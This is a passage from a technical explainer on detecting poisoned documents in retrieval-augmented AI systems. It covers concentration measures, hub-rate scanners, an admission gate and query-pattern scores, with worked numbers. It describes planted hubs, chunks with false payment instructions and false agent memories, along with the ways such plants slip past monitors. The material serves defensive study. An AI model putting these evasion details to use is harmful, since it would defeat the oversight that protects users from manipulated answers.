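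Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, used visitor traffic as the baseline and got the opposite result. In the median country, the Herfindahl index of news citations was 1.23 times that of traffic for Grok and 2.08 times for Gemini, with three other systems in between. Both findings can be true because one compares citations with a page of search results and the other with the public's reading habits. Carragher and Carley point out that AI systems cite few sources by design, so some extra concentration may be unavoidable.

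### Comparing a source with its own past

A fixed limit, such as an alert for any source with a 20% share, would flag a popular handbook every day and miss a planted document on a rare subject. Comparing each source's overall share with last month's isn't enough either, because people's questions change. A source's overall share is the average of its shares within each topic, weighted by how much of the traffic each topic receives:

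share(s) = Σₜ wₜ · share(s within t)

Here wₜ is the fraction of all slots that belong to queries on topic t. A source's overall share can rise because people ask more about its subject or because it takes more of the slots within a topic. Only a change within a topic suggests that something has happened to the documents or the search.

Suppose the staff handbook fills 80% of the slots for questions about leave and 2% of the slots for everything else. In October, leave questions make up 5% of the traffic, so the handbook's overall share is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 2% = 5.9%. In December they make up 25%, and its share rises to 21.5% without any change to the handbook or the index. A new document also takes 60% of the slots for questions about expense claims. That topic is only 1% of the traffic, so the document's overall share is 0.6%, and nobody would notice it in a ranking of the whole store.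 Comparing shares within each topic reveals the new document, which goes from 0 to 60% on expense claims, and shows no change in the handbook, which stays at 80% on leave.

Chang, Meng and Ganguly (2025), in *T-Retrievability*, also argue for measuring within topics. They ran 101,093 real search queries against 8.8 million passages with five retrieval methods. The Gini coefficient was 0.39 to 0.47 over the whole collection, but when they sorted the queries by meaning into 5,000 groups, the average within a group was 0.28 to 0.31. They conclude that much of the apparent bias across a collection may reflect differences in relevance. Some of the drop is probably due to group size, since a group has about 20 queries on average, which gives passages few chances to appear repeatedly. The coefficient also varied widely between topics, reaching 0.54 to 0.74 in the most concentrated group, depending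 on the method.

Pooling topics can hide dominance within each one. If one source fills every slot on travel and another fills every slot on pensions, each topic has a Herfindahl index of 1. Pooled in equal amounts, the two topics have an index of 0.5, the same as if both sources had split every topic evenly. Adding more topics, each dominated by a different source, lowers the index further.

Even within one topic, a source's share of citations varies over time. Sielinski, who works for the AI-visibility company IQRush, sent the same 200 questions about running gear to three engines every ten minutes for about four hours. The leading website's share of citations ranged from 12.0% to 14.6% on Perplexity and from 5.3% to 7.7% on Gemini. In a separate nine-day test, Yahoo's share of the citations about multivitamins in OpenAI's search ranged from 9.2% to 16.0%. Sielinski also found that the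 text of the cited pages stayed mostly the same, so the engines caused most of this variation.

Schulte and colleagues found that the sources in repeated Perplexity answers overlapped by 0.28 on average, while *Ask Again* found 0.85, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. Because measurements of the same engine can differ this much, operators have to measure normal variation on their own system. A company search that doesn't rewrite queries should return nearly the same list each time for the same question, so most of its variation will come from what people ask.

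Sampling error is larger for topics with few queries. If a source reached 20 of 200 queries last month, or 10%, its true reach could be anywhere from about 7% to 15%. If it reached 2 of 20, the range is about 3% to 30%. A rise from 10% to 13% falls within both ranges, while a rise to 60% is far outside them. The operator should calculate these ranges from whole queries instead of individual slots, because slots in the same list are not independent. Narrower topics allow more relevant comparisons but contain fewer queries, so the operator has to balance the two.

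A new document has a past share of zero, so dividing its current share by its past share would give it an infinite score. To compare which outlets different providers favour, Yang uses a log-odds ratio with a Dirichlet prior, which avoids this problem by adding background counts to each source before comparing the odds. Three appearances after a week with none then give a modest score. A monitor could use the same method to compare this week with earlier weeks.

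The comparison also works only if the earlier period was clean. If a planted document already dominated expense questions during that period, its 60% share will look normal. Someone should therefore read the largest sources in each important topic when monitoring begins, before accepting their shares as a baseline.

### What counts as one source

All these measures depend on what the operator counts as one source. In the worked example, suppose the source with 30% of the slots is one person who uploaded 30 documents under different names, and each document has a 1% share. An operator who counts names would find 100 equal sources and an index of 0.01, as in the "before" column. Counting people in the same log would give the "after" column, with 71 sources, an index of 0.097 and an effective number of about 10.

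Each unit produces its own errors:

| Unit | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Chunk | A long document's influence disappears among its many chunks |
| Document | Copies and old editions look like independent sources |
| Website | Unrelated authors on Wikipedia or Reddit look like one source |
| Uploading account | A nightly import job looks like the author of the whole store |
| Owner | Records of who owns what are missing or out of date |

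Carragher and Carley matched 9,761 news websites to their owners and calculated the Herfindahl index of visitor traffic in 77 countries. Grouping websites by owner, rather than counting each one separately, raised the index by a median factor of 1.30. A market with more owners can still be more concentrated. The United Kingdom has 215 identified owners and Türkiye has only 26, but the British market is more concentrated, with 5.3 effective owners against 7.4, because the BBC receives 40% of the traffic.

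Identifying owners is difficult even for public companies. Carragher and Carley took their ownership data from Wikipedia and Wikidata, and it agreed with a specialist directory of American newspapers for 73.5% of the websites that both covered. Agreement rose to 93.6% when they also accepted the previous owner, so most of the mismatches were recent sales that nobody had recorded. Only 1,653 of the 4,584 news websites that AI systems cited had an owner label. They counted all state-controlled media in a country as one owner, because treating the outlets as independent would make the market look more competitive than it is.

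These errors are mostly accidental, but an owner who hides by using many unconnected names can make any measure that relies on names look normal. In a company's document store, an operator can use the log of document changes to calculate shares by document, account and department. If an account's share rises sharply while the share of each of its documents stays small, its influence is spread over many files. Nearly identical texts and uploads within minutes of each other can suggest that several accounts belong together, although colleagues working on one project leave the same traces.

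Even without knowing who owns the documents, the operator can calculate what share of each topic's slots goes to those added in the past 30 days. If 30 new documents each take 1% of a topic's slots, none of them stands out, but the combined share of new documents rises by 30 percentage points. A large legitimate import has the same effect, so the next step is to look for an approved change that explains the rise.

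## Documents retrieved for too many unrelated queries

Comparing sources' shares of the results within each topic can reveal a source that dominates one subject. It works less well for a chunk that fills only one slot per result list but appears across dozens of subjects, because its share of each topic stays modest. The hub rate, the share of queries whose top-k results contain the chunk, measures this kind of influence directly. But some chunks become hubs without anyone planting them, so a detector has to distinguish natural hubs from adversarial ones.

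### Why hubs arise without an attacker

Natural hubs result from geometry. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) generated 10,000 random points, listed the five nearest neighbours of each, and counted how many lists each point appeared in. The average is always five, because the lists have 50,000 places for 10,000 points. In three dimensions no point appeared in more than about a dozen lists, but in 100 dimensions a few points appeared in more than a hundred, while many others appeared in few or none. Skewness, which measures how far a distribution stretches to one side, rose from 0.12 in three dimensions to 1.5 in 20 and 5.4 in 100.

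Hubs lie near the centre of the data. A central point is closer on average to all the others, and this advantage grows with the number of dimensions. If the points are normally distributed in 100 dimensions, for example, a typical point is about 10 units from the centre, and the standard deviation of that distance is 0.7. A point two standard deviations closer in, at 8.6 units, is on average 13.2 units from the other points, compared with 14.1 units for a typical point. This difference is about as large as the standard deviation of a typical point's distances to the others, so the central point appears in far more lists of nearest neighbours.

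In these experiments, cosine similarity produced no hubs when the points were normally distributed around the origin, because it ignores distance from the origin and no direction was more central than another. Radovanović and colleagues don't expect such data in most practical settings, and the embeddings of real texts usually crowd together in some directions.

They also found that skewness generally increased with the number of dimensions across 50 real data sets (a correlation of 0.62). Skewness correlated more strongly, at 0.80, with an estimate of how many dimensions the data effectively use. Real data form clusters, and the hubs tended to be near the centre of their own cluster. In a document store, a natural hub is therefore probably retrieved most often for queries about its own subject, and a detector can check for this pattern as well as the hub rate.

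### How far a planted hub can exceed a natural one

Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, compared natural hubs with a crafted one in a system that finds photographs from captions. They searched 5,000 photographs using 25,000 captions, an average of five per photograph. The most frequent natural hub ranked first for 102 captions, and one crafted image ranked first for 21,136. Any monitor that counted how often each item appeared in results would detect a gap this large.

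The gap was much smaller in a test that used photographs of birds to find other photographs of birds. There, the crafted image ranked first only 1.9 times as often as the strongest natural hub. Zhang and colleagues suggest that searches within one type of media are harder to manipulate because their embeddings are more compact. A RAG system that compares text with text may be more like the bird search than the caption search, so operators may not see a 200-fold gap for every planted hub.

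The bird test also produced a hub that would be missed by logging only the first result for each query. With the same embedding model, the crafted image ranked first for only 4.1% of queries but was in the top ten for 90.7%. In a store of 200 photographs, the average photograph is in the top ten for 5% of queries.

### The average hub rate

The average hub rate depends only on k and the number of chunks. If a monitor runs M queries, the results have M × k slots. Sharing them among N chunks gives an average of Mk/N appearances per chunk, and dividing by M gives

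average hub rate = k/N

The average doesn't depend on the number or choice of queries. A planted hub can't change it either, since every slot it takes is one that another chunk loses.

| Chunks in the store (N) | Results per query (k) | Average hub rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 2.5% |
| 5,010 | 20 | 0.4% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 0.002% |

The second row matches one of Habler and colleagues' test collections. Their figure of 2–5% for normal documents is therefore five to twelve times the average in their own test, and would be hundreds of times the average in a store of 100,000 chunks. An operator should calculate k/N before deciding that a hub rate is normal. When filters restrict who can see a chunk, the operator should do this separately for the chunks and queries within each filter.

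### Cisco's detector, step by step

The Adversarial Hubness Detector, built by Habler and colleagues at Cisco, is an open-source scanner for document stores. It can generate its own queries, so it doesn't need a retrieval log. Its queries are the embeddings of randomly chosen stored items, the centres of clusters of items, and real user queries if the operator has them. The tests used 10,000 queries, half of them random items and half cluster centres, on stores of about 5,000 items, or about two queries per item. At that ratio, a store of a million chunks would need about two million queries.

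The scanner runs each query and counts how often each item appears in the results. It can give more weight to items that appear near the top of the list or very close to the query. Suppose the weight is 1 divided by the rank. A chunk that comes first in 30 lists scores 30, while one that comes tenth in 100 lists scores 10. This weighting favours chunks that rank near the top, but it would lower the score of a hub like the crafted bird photograph, which was usually in the top ten but rarely first.

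The next step is to measure how unusual each hub rate is. An ordinary z-score subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, but extreme hubs inflate both. The scanner uses the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) instead. The MAD is the median of the distances between the individual values and their median. In the standard form,

z = (h − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

where h is the chunk's hub rate. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal the standard deviation when the data are normally distributed. Habler and colleagues treat scores above 5 as potential threats.

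For example, take nine chunks with hub rates of 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.3%, 0.4%, 0.5%, 0.5%, 0.6%, 0.7% and 30%. The median is 0.5%. The sorted distances from it are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 29.5 percentage points, so their median, the MAD, is 0.2 points. The last chunk's score is 29.5 / (1.4826 × 0.2), or about 99. With the mean (3.7%) and standard deviation (9.3 points) instead, its score would be only 2.8, and a threshold of 5 would not flag it.

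This advantage shrinks in a large store with few hubs. If equally strong hubs make up a fraction p of the store, their ordinary z-score can't exceed √((1 − p)/p). For one hub in nine chunks, the limit is 2.8, as in the example, but for ten hubs in 5,010 items, it is 22. The limit falls below 5 only when hubs make up more than about 4% of the store.

An item can also have a high hub rate because one subject is popular, so the scanner clusters the queries by meaning and measures how widely each item's appearances are spread across the clusters. It calculates the Shannon entropy of the appearances and divides it by the maximum possible value, the logarithm of the number of clusters. Scores range from 0 for an item that appears in only one cluster to 1 for an item that appears equally often in all of them. In the tests, planted hubs with broad reach scored 0.92 and those aimed at one topic scored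 0.06. The score is unreliable for items with few appearances. With 40 clusters, an item that appears three times, each in a different cluster, scores only 0.30, even though its appearances are as spread out as three can be.

For the 200 most suspicious items, the scanner then adds random noise to the queries and repeats the search. A normal item tends to drop out of the results as the queries move to other subjects, while a hub should keep most of its appearances. The default noise is mild, leaving each query with a cosine similarity of about 0.98 to the original in the 512-dimensional space used in the image tests. Habler and colleagues used noise 15 times as strong in their stability test, which would lower the similarity to about 0.28. The main type of planted hub still changed its number of appearances by less than 4%.

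They also tested a more fragile type of planted hub, whose number of appearances changed by up to 68%. They credit the stability check with detecting this type, but their formula gives stable items a higher score, so it is unclear how the same score can flag both stable and fragile hubs. Until this is resolved, reviewers should probably use stability to describe a suspicious chunk, not to clear one.

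The scanner can also calculate hub rates separately for each topic and look for items whose rate is far higher in one topic than in the others. It can check for near-duplicate items and, in stores that mix media, for items retrieved too often for queries in another medium, such as images retrieved for too many text queries.

Finally, the scanner multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. The default weights are 1.0 for the hub z-score, 0.5 each for the topic and mixed-media scores, 0.3 for spread and 0.2 for stability. The following invented scores, all scaled from 0 to 1, show how this works in a text-only store:

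| Chunk | Hub z-score | Topic | Spread | Stability | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted hub with broad reach | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.40 |
| Company contacts page | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.07 |
| Planted hub for one topic | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.86 |

The contacts page ranks above the hub planted for one topic, so a reviewer with time for only two alerts would miss that hub.

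Scaling is optional in the scanner, and it changes the result. If all scores were between 0 and 1, the combined score could not exceed 2.5. Habler and colleagues report scores of 13 to 17 for planted hubs, so the unscaled z-score presumably made up most of the total. Spread, which adds at most 0.3, could then reorder only items with similar z-scores.

### When the median is zero

The median-based score can be undefined in large stores. Habler and colleagues also scanned a million clean passages with the same settings as in their attack tests. If those settings were 10,000 queries with 20 results each, the searches returned at most 200,000 different passages, so at least 80% of the passages never appeared. More than half of the hub rates would then be zero, which makes both the median and the MAD zero, and the formula would divide by zero. Habler and colleagues describe their method as numerically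 stable but don't explain how it handles this case.

Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, prevent the division by zero with a minimum value for the denominator:

z = (h − median) / max(1.4826 × MAD, 1/n)

Here n is the number of queries. If the median and the MAD are both zero, the score becomes h × n, which is the number of times the chunk appeared. The paper's results show this for a store of 100,000 documents and 5,571 queries. The median natural hub had a hub rate of 0.0011, or about six appearances, and a z-score of 6.0. A natural hub at the 99th percentile had 16 appearances and a z-score of 16.0.

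A fixed threshold is then unreliable because the score rises with the number of queries. A chunk with a hub rate of 0.1% scores 1 after 1,000 queries and 10 after 10,000, although nothing about the chunk has changed. Comparing the score with a normal distribution is also misleading. Habler and colleagues note that a z-score of 6 has a probability of about 1 in 500 million in a normal distribution, but half of Pathak and Sharma's 1,000 natural hubs scored at least that high.

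None of this affects the order of alerts for reviewers who work through a fixed number of them. All z-scores in one scan use the same median and denominator, so ranking chunks by z-score gives the same list as ranking them by hub rate. The problem does affect thresholds and combined scores. An operator can avoid it by using the hub rate itself, or by calculating the median and MAD only for chunks that appeared at least once.

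### How well the detector found planted hubs

Habler and colleagues ran their main tests on three collections: Food-101 (photographs of dishes), MS-COCO (everyday photographs), and FiQA (financial texts). They planted five or ten hubs in each and reviewed the highest-scoring items.

| Collection | Items | Planted hubs | Alert budget | Alerts | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | 5,010 | 10 | 0.2% | 10 | 90% | 90% |
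| Food-101 | 5,010 | 10 | 0.4% | 20 | 100% | 50% |
| MS-COCO | 5,008 | 10 | 0.2% | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| MS-COCO | 5,008 | 10 | 0.4% | 20 | 100% | 50% |
| FiQA | 5,005 | 5 | 0.1% | 5 | 100% | 100% |

The smaller budget in each collection equals the number of planted hubs, which an operator wouldn't know in advance. FiQA is the only text collection, so the result most relevant to an ordinary RAG system is based on five planted items.

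Most of the success came from the hub rate. On Food-101, the hub score alone found 80% of the planted hubs with a 0.2% budget. Adding the spread score raised this to 100%, while the full set of detectors found 90%. The extra detectors didn't help in this test, but a difference of one hub doesn't show that they do harm.

Planted hubs aimed at one topic were much harder to find. Habler and colleagues tested 10 of them alongside 15 harmless hubs with broad reach. A scan of the whole store, limited to 10 alerts, found none of the planted hubs because the harmless ones filled all 10 places. The AUC was still 0.995, which in a store of about 5,000 items means roughly 25 harmless items ranked above the average planted one. A reviewer with time for 50 alerts might therefore have found most of the planted hubs.

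Recall rose to 100% when the researchers restricted the queries to the targeted topic, but they already knew which topic to scan. An operator who didn't know would have to scan all 101 topics in Food-101, and reviewing ten alerts for each would mean up to 1,010 alerts, or a fifth of the store. The operator could instead scan only the topics where a false answer would do the most damage, such as payments or medical advice.

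Pathak and Sharma reran Cisco's detector on their own documents and found no benefit from scoring each topic separately, since both versions found every planted hub. They attribute this to the shape of the embedding space, where the average query on a topic pointed in much the same direction as the average of all queries, with mean cosine similarities of 0.47 to 0.96 across five embedding models. A chunk that attracted many queries on one topic therefore attracted others as well. The exception was research on COVID-19, a narrow, isolated subject with only 50 queries, where an effective hub could have a low overall hub rate. Scoring by topic performed even worse there, because genuine documents on the subject were also concentrated.

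These results are compatible. Cisco's test had more harmless hubs than alerts, so topic scans helped by keeping those hubs from using up the alerts. With fewer harmless hubs, a scan of the whole store may be enough unless the subject is isolated.

Detection also becomes harder as planted documents make up more of the store. The next table shows the AUC of the hub z-score alone. CodeSearchNet contains program code, and PubMed contains medical abstracts.

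| Planted share of the store | FiQA | PubMed | CodeSearchNet | Food-101 | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Habler and colleagues attribute the decline to a shift in the baseline. The fixed number of results per query probably contributes too. In a store of 5,000 items with 20 results per query, 100 planted hubs (2%) can each appear in up to 20% of the lists on average. With 1,500 hubs (30%), the average can't exceed about 1.3%, because they share the same 20 slots. Together they may still fill every list, but no single hub stands out. Habler and colleagues point out that an attack of this size should be visible in the record of new documents.

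The largest weakness of all these tests is that the planted hubs were not designed to avoid the detector. Habler and colleagues acknowledge this and leave adaptive attackers to future work. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026) reports that checks based on hub counts detected 0% of a group of documents planted to influence one topic. The high recall figures therefore apply to undisguised hubs that are retrieved for queries on many topics.

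### Checking a document before it enters the store

A periodic scan can find a hub only after it has entered the store, and users may retrieve it in the meantime. Pathak and Sharma proposed an admission-time gate in June 2026, which estimates a document's hub rate before the system adds it to the index. The gate keeps a fixed set of sentinel queries, meaning queries reserved for testing. For each sentinel qⱼ it stores τⱼ, the similarity of the k-th best document now in the store. A new document d would enter that query's top-k only if its similarity exceeded τⱼ, so its expected hub rate is

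h(d) = (number of sentinels for which sim(d, qⱼ) > τⱼ) / M

where M is the number of sentinels. If h(d) is above a threshold, the gate holds the document for review.

Pathak and Sharma tested this on 100,000 financial and biomedical documents. They used 5,571 sentinels, made up of about 5,000 test queries and 500 cluster centres, and none overlapped with the attackers' queries. They set the threshold at 0.0007, or about four sentinels, so that the gate would hold 1% of a separate sample of 5,000 random documents.

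The gate caught all 24 planted hubs with broad reach. It also caught every hub aimed at one topic at the main test setting, and at least 92.5% at the other settings where the hubs still reached a fifth of their topic. These tests used embeddings created directly rather than from text. When the hubs had to be actual text, recall averaged 91% over five runs and was 79% in the worst one. Recall for topic hubs also depended on the embedding model, and was only 58% with e5-large-v2, one of the five models tested.

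The false-positive rate depended heavily on the type of document:

| Harmless documents | Tested | Held by the gate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random documents from the store | 2,000 | 24 | 1.2% |
| Definitions and overviews | 1,500 | 16 | 1.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 1,500 | 0 | 0% |
| Natural hubs | 1,000 | 862 | 86.2% |

Definitions and overviews were no more likely to trigger the gate than random documents, so a general subject doesn't by itself make a document a hub. But the gate couldn't distinguish natural hubs from planted ones. It held 86% of natural hubs, defined as the top 1% of documents by number of appearances, and 94% in a second collection of general web texts. At the 86% rate, natural hubs account for about 0.86 percentage points of the 1.2% of harmless documents held overall, so they would make up roughly 70% of the harmless documents in the review queue.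 Natural hubs are often the documents that users retrieve most.

Pathak and Sharma leave these cases to checks of provenance, or where a document came from. Provenance is useful as a second step after the gate but can't replace it. If the gate holds a new page from the HR team's usual account, a reviewer can approve it quickly and spend more time on one from an unknown account. On its own, a rule that rejected every document from an untrusted source would keep its false-positive rate at or below 1% only if at least 99% of harmless documents came from sources already marked as trusted.

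The gate added only 0.9 milliseconds to a process that took 29.3 milliseconds per document, most of it spent calculating the embedding. Using an approximate index changed 1.2% of the gate's decisions, none of them about planted hubs. Pathak and Sharma still recommend periodic scans, since users may ask questions unlike any of the sentinels.

### Sample queries and real logs

Both the scanner and the gate depend on how closely their test queries resemble real ones. Pathak and Sharma compared hub rates from the sentinels with counts from all 10,200 queries in their collection. The rank correlation was 0.77 with the original sentinels, which covered about half of the queries, and 0.92 with 8,000 sentinels. The original sentinels gave a reasonable but imperfect estimate, even though they came from the same collection.

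Queries made from stored documents are a weaker substitute for real ones, because people's questions don't look like documents. The embedding of a short, informal question like "How long can I stay home after the baby comes?" may be some distance from that of the handbook's formal paragraph about parental leave. In *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026), a detector that used test queries drawn from the stored documents was highly effective against one form of attack but largely failed against another, whose planted items lay closer to real queries than to documents. Habler and colleagues also warn that accuracy depends on representative queries, although their main tests used only queries made from stored items.

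A retrieval log contains the real questions, but it has gaps of its own:

| | Replayed sample queries | Retrieval log |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest possible alert | Before the document enters the index | After a user's query retrieves it |
| Rare subjects | Covered if the operator includes them | Few queries, or none |
| Popular questions | No effect if each appears once | Raise the hub rates of useful pages |
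| Comparison over time | Same queries each time | Queries change from week to week |
| Main blind spot | Questions that the sample doesn't resemble | Documents that nobody has retrieved yet |

Real demand can reveal attacks that sample queries miss. *Coverage Is Not Containment*, an August follow-up by Pathak and Sharma (2026), showed that their own gate fails against groups of planted documents that each look ordinary. The best classifier that used only the documents and sentinel queries found 4.2% of these attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. A detector that also used the demand for each query found all of them at the same false-positive rate. This supports keeping a retrieval log even when every document has passed a check on entry.

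A small sample of real queries is enough to detect hubs with broad reach. A chunk with a hub rate of 20% will appear about 100 times in 500 queries, while a natural hub with a rate of 0.11%, the median in the gate tests, will usually appear once or not at all. The 500 queries should all be different and preferably cover varied subjects.

Comparing a chunk's two hub rates also helps interpret an alert. If the rate is high in the log but low for the sample queries, many users may be asking about the chunk's subject, or the sample may not resemble their questions. The reviewer can check this by reading the logged queries that retrieved the chunk. If the rate is high for the sample queries but low in the log, the chunk could be retrieved much more often once people ask about other subjects, and the operator has time to inspect it before that happens.

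*Your Model's Memory Has Been Compromised* (Chang, Habler and Narajala), Cisco's announcement of the scanner, recommends scanning a flagged document for malicious content. If the result is unclear, the system can lower the document's similarity scores without deleting it. Zhang and colleagues tested a correction of this kind, called querybank normalisation, which lowers the scores of items that closely match many typical queries. It reduced the share of captions for which the crafted image ranked first from 85% to zero, and slightly improved ordinary searches. But images aimed at one group of related captions still ranked first for 95% of those captions, down from 100%, because the typical queries included too few captions from that group.

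## Documents retrieved only for a few chosen queries

A planted document aimed at one question can look ordinary in overall counts. For example, a company has 100,000 chunks in its store, and its staff send 100,000 queries a month that return five results each, so the average chunk appears five times a month. Someone plants three chunks with false instructions for changing a supplier's bank details, a subject staff ask about 12 times a month. If all three appear every time, each has a hub rate of 0.012%, which many genuine chunks will exceed. Together they fill 36 of the month's 500,000 result slots, or 0.007%. But they also fill 36 of the 60 slots for questions about bank details, so the model gets more planted text than genuine text for each of those questions.

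Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, measured this effect with three planted passages per question and five results per query. At least one planted passage reached the results in 94.1% of cases, and all three did in 52.9%. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) warns for the same reason that the poisoned share of a whole store is a poor guide to what a particular query will retrieve.

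Scanning for hubs one topic at a time can help, but only if the operator scans the right topic. Operators can also check what kind of query retrieves a document, when it starts to appear, which documents appear with it, or where its embedding lies.

### Comparing sensitive and ordinary queries

Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, proposes a score called query pattern differential (QPD). The operator labels some queries as sensitive, such as those about payments or passwords, and the rest as benign. For each document d,

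QPD(d) = freq_sensitive(d) / (freq_sensitive(d) + freq_benign(d))

where the two frequencies measure how often d appears for each kind of query. A score near 1 means that the document appears almost only for sensitive queries, which Thornton treats as the signature of a targeted poisoned document.

Here are some invented scores for the company above, assuming that 5,000 of its 100,000 queries are sensitive:

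| Document | Sensitive queries | Benign queries | QPD | Adjusted QPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted page on bank details | 12 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Genuine payment procedure | 240 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Old memo about an invoice | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Old memo about parking | 0 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Company glossary | 500 | 9,500 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The invoice memo gets the maximum score from a single retrieval, because a document that appears once can only score 0 or 1. Scores based on one retrieval will be common in a large store. *Exposing Query Identification for Search Transparency* (2021) found that a few passages appeared for many queries, while a long tail appeared for few or none. A document that never appears has no score, since the formula would divide zero by zero.

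A simple correction for small counts is to add 1 to the sensitive count and 2 to the total. Every document then starts at 0.5 and moves towards 0 or 1 as evidence accumulates. This lowers the invoice memo's score to 0.67, but it also ranks the genuine payment procedure above the planted page. No correction for small counts can reliably separate the two, because a genuine document about payments should also appear mainly for questions about payments. The reviewer needs other information, such as who uploaded each document.

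QPD also depends on whether "frequency" means a count or a rate, which Thornton's formula doesn't specify. The glossary appears for 10% of sensitive queries and 10% of benign ones. It scores 0.05 with counts, but 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.10), or 0.5, with rates. The choice matters more for a planted document that sometimes appears for other subjects. A planted document that appears for 12 sensitive queries and 36 benign ones scores 0.25 with counts and 0.86 with rates. Rates are probably better, because the score then doesn't change when people simply ask more benign questions.

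Someone also has to decide which queries are sensitive. If the labeller treats a change of bank details as routine office work, all 12 queries count as benign and the planted page scores 0. An attacker may also target a subject that nobody thought to protect. The Zenity Labs demonstration targeted the question of who would be Microsoft's next chief executive, which few companies would have listed as a sensitive topic.

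Even with perfect labels, QPD cannot detect some planted text because it is also retrieved often for unrelated queries. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested false memories planted in AI agents, which store notes and retrieve them during later tasks. With five results per query, planted memories about how the model should behave appeared for only 3–6% of queries unrelated to the attacker's goal. Planted memories about actions the agent should take appeared for 98–99% of unrelated queries, so their QPD would be close to that of the glossary.

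### How QPD performed in tests

Thornton compared QPD with three other detectors on two collections, Security Stack Exchange (67,941 documents from a question-and-answer forum about computer security) and FEVER (96,561 Wikipedia articles). The keyword detector flags documents with rare words, the drift detector flags embeddings far from the collection's average, and the clustering detector flags documents that appear together unusually often.

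Thornton reports F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R) and is high only when both are high. These are the best scores each method reached:

| Detector | FEVER | Security Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| QPD | 0.632 | 0.171 |
| Keyword | 0.400 | 0.010 |
| Drift | 0.182 | 0.014 |
| Clustering | 0.182 | 0.003 |

QPD did best on both collections, but it still scored poorly on the security forum. If it found at least half of the planted documents there, its F1 of 0.171 implies that about nine out of ten flagged documents were harmless. An operator would usually score lower, because choosing the best threshold requires knowing which documents are planted.

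The comparison is also very small. Thornton ran nine attack trials on each collection, three for each of three scenarios, and describes the detection results as exploratory. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, which Thornton equates with fewer than ten alerts a day, QPD found 16.7% of the planted documents on the forum and 66.7% on FEVER. The keyword detector found 66.7% and 100%, respectively, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. These figures are all multiples of one-sixth, so the test may have included as few as six planted documents. In that case, one more detection would raise recall by 17 percentage points.

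### Why specialised collections hide planted text

The keyword detector shows most clearly why the forum was harder. It scores each word by its inverse document frequency and averages the scores over the document. The inverse document frequency is ln(N/n), where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. In an encyclopedia of 100,000 articles, a technical term that appears in 10 of them scores ln(10,000), or 9.2. If 20,000 of 100,000 forum posts use the same term, it scores 1.6. A planted text about bypassing a login therefore stands out on Wikipedia but looks normal on a forum where people discuss the subject every day.

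On the forum, the planted documents stayed below Thornton's limit of appearing for 30% of benign queries in six of the nine trials. On FEVER, they never stayed below it and typically appeared for 50–70% of benign queries. Thornton attributes this to vocabulary, since any query with a word related to security could retrieve them. FEVER probably also had few genuine articles on security that could be retrieved instead. Most company document stores are specialised, so the forum results are probably a better guide to them, although two collections are too few to establish a general rule.

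The FEVER figures make QPD's success there harder to interpret. When the formula uses rates, a document that appears for every sensitive query and half of the benign ones has a QPD of 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. Yet the score separated planted documents from most others, probably because almost no other document had a score. Each of the three scenarios had one sensitive query and five benign ones, with ten results per query. If the detection test used only those 18 queries, at most 180 of the 96,561 articles could have appeared. In a log of 100,000 queries, far more legitimate documents would have high scores, and QPD would probably produce many more false alarms.

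### A dormant document that suddenly appears

A document planted for a rare question may sit unused for months, then be retrieved several times in a short period when people start to ask that question. Thornton suggests giving recent retrievals more weight, so that a sudden increase for a dormant document raises an alert. Thornton did not test this signal, because a test would need a system that had run for a long time.

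In a store of 100,000 documents that each appear once a month on average, at random times, about 54 will appear at least twice on any given day by chance. Only about two a year will appear four or more times in one day. Flagging documents that appear four times in a day would therefore raise few false alarms if queries were independent, but real queries come in bursts. A tax deadline, a power cut or a new policy can bring dozens of old documents back into use in one morning. The reviewer can check whether related documents became active at the same time. If the whole payments section is retrieved more often before the end of the financial year, the cause is probably harmless. A single obscure page that becomes active while the official procedure drops from its usual place in the results deserves closer review.

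The closest later test is Pathak and Sharma's August study, which concerns new documents. Its detector works at retrieval time because checks at upload can't reliably distinguish a coordinated group of planted documents from a genuine batch on a niche subject. It combines the share of a query's results that entered the store recently with the number of different queries that retrieve the same group of new documents. A useful new guide to expense claims should appear for many differently worded questions, while a planted group appears for few queries besides its target.

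The detector achieved perfect recall in a test with 300 simulated attacks and 300 genuine uploads, and it flagged none of the 714 ordinary queries that retrieved genuine new material. However, Pathak and Sharma warn that the signal weakens when the targeted question is popular or the documents are no longer new. A genuine document on a rare subject may also have only one reader in its first month, which would make it look much like an attack. The detector doesn't cover Thornton's case either, because a document that has been dormant for six months no longer counts as recent. There still seems to be no published test of the signal for dormant documents.

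### Pairs that appear together too often

Some attacks depend on several documents reaching the model together. Thornton's tests used pairs, and the retrieval log shows such a pair as two documents that keep appearing in the same result lists. One way to measure this is lift, which compares the number of shared lists with the number expected by chance:

lift(A, B) = n_AB × M / (n_A × n_B)

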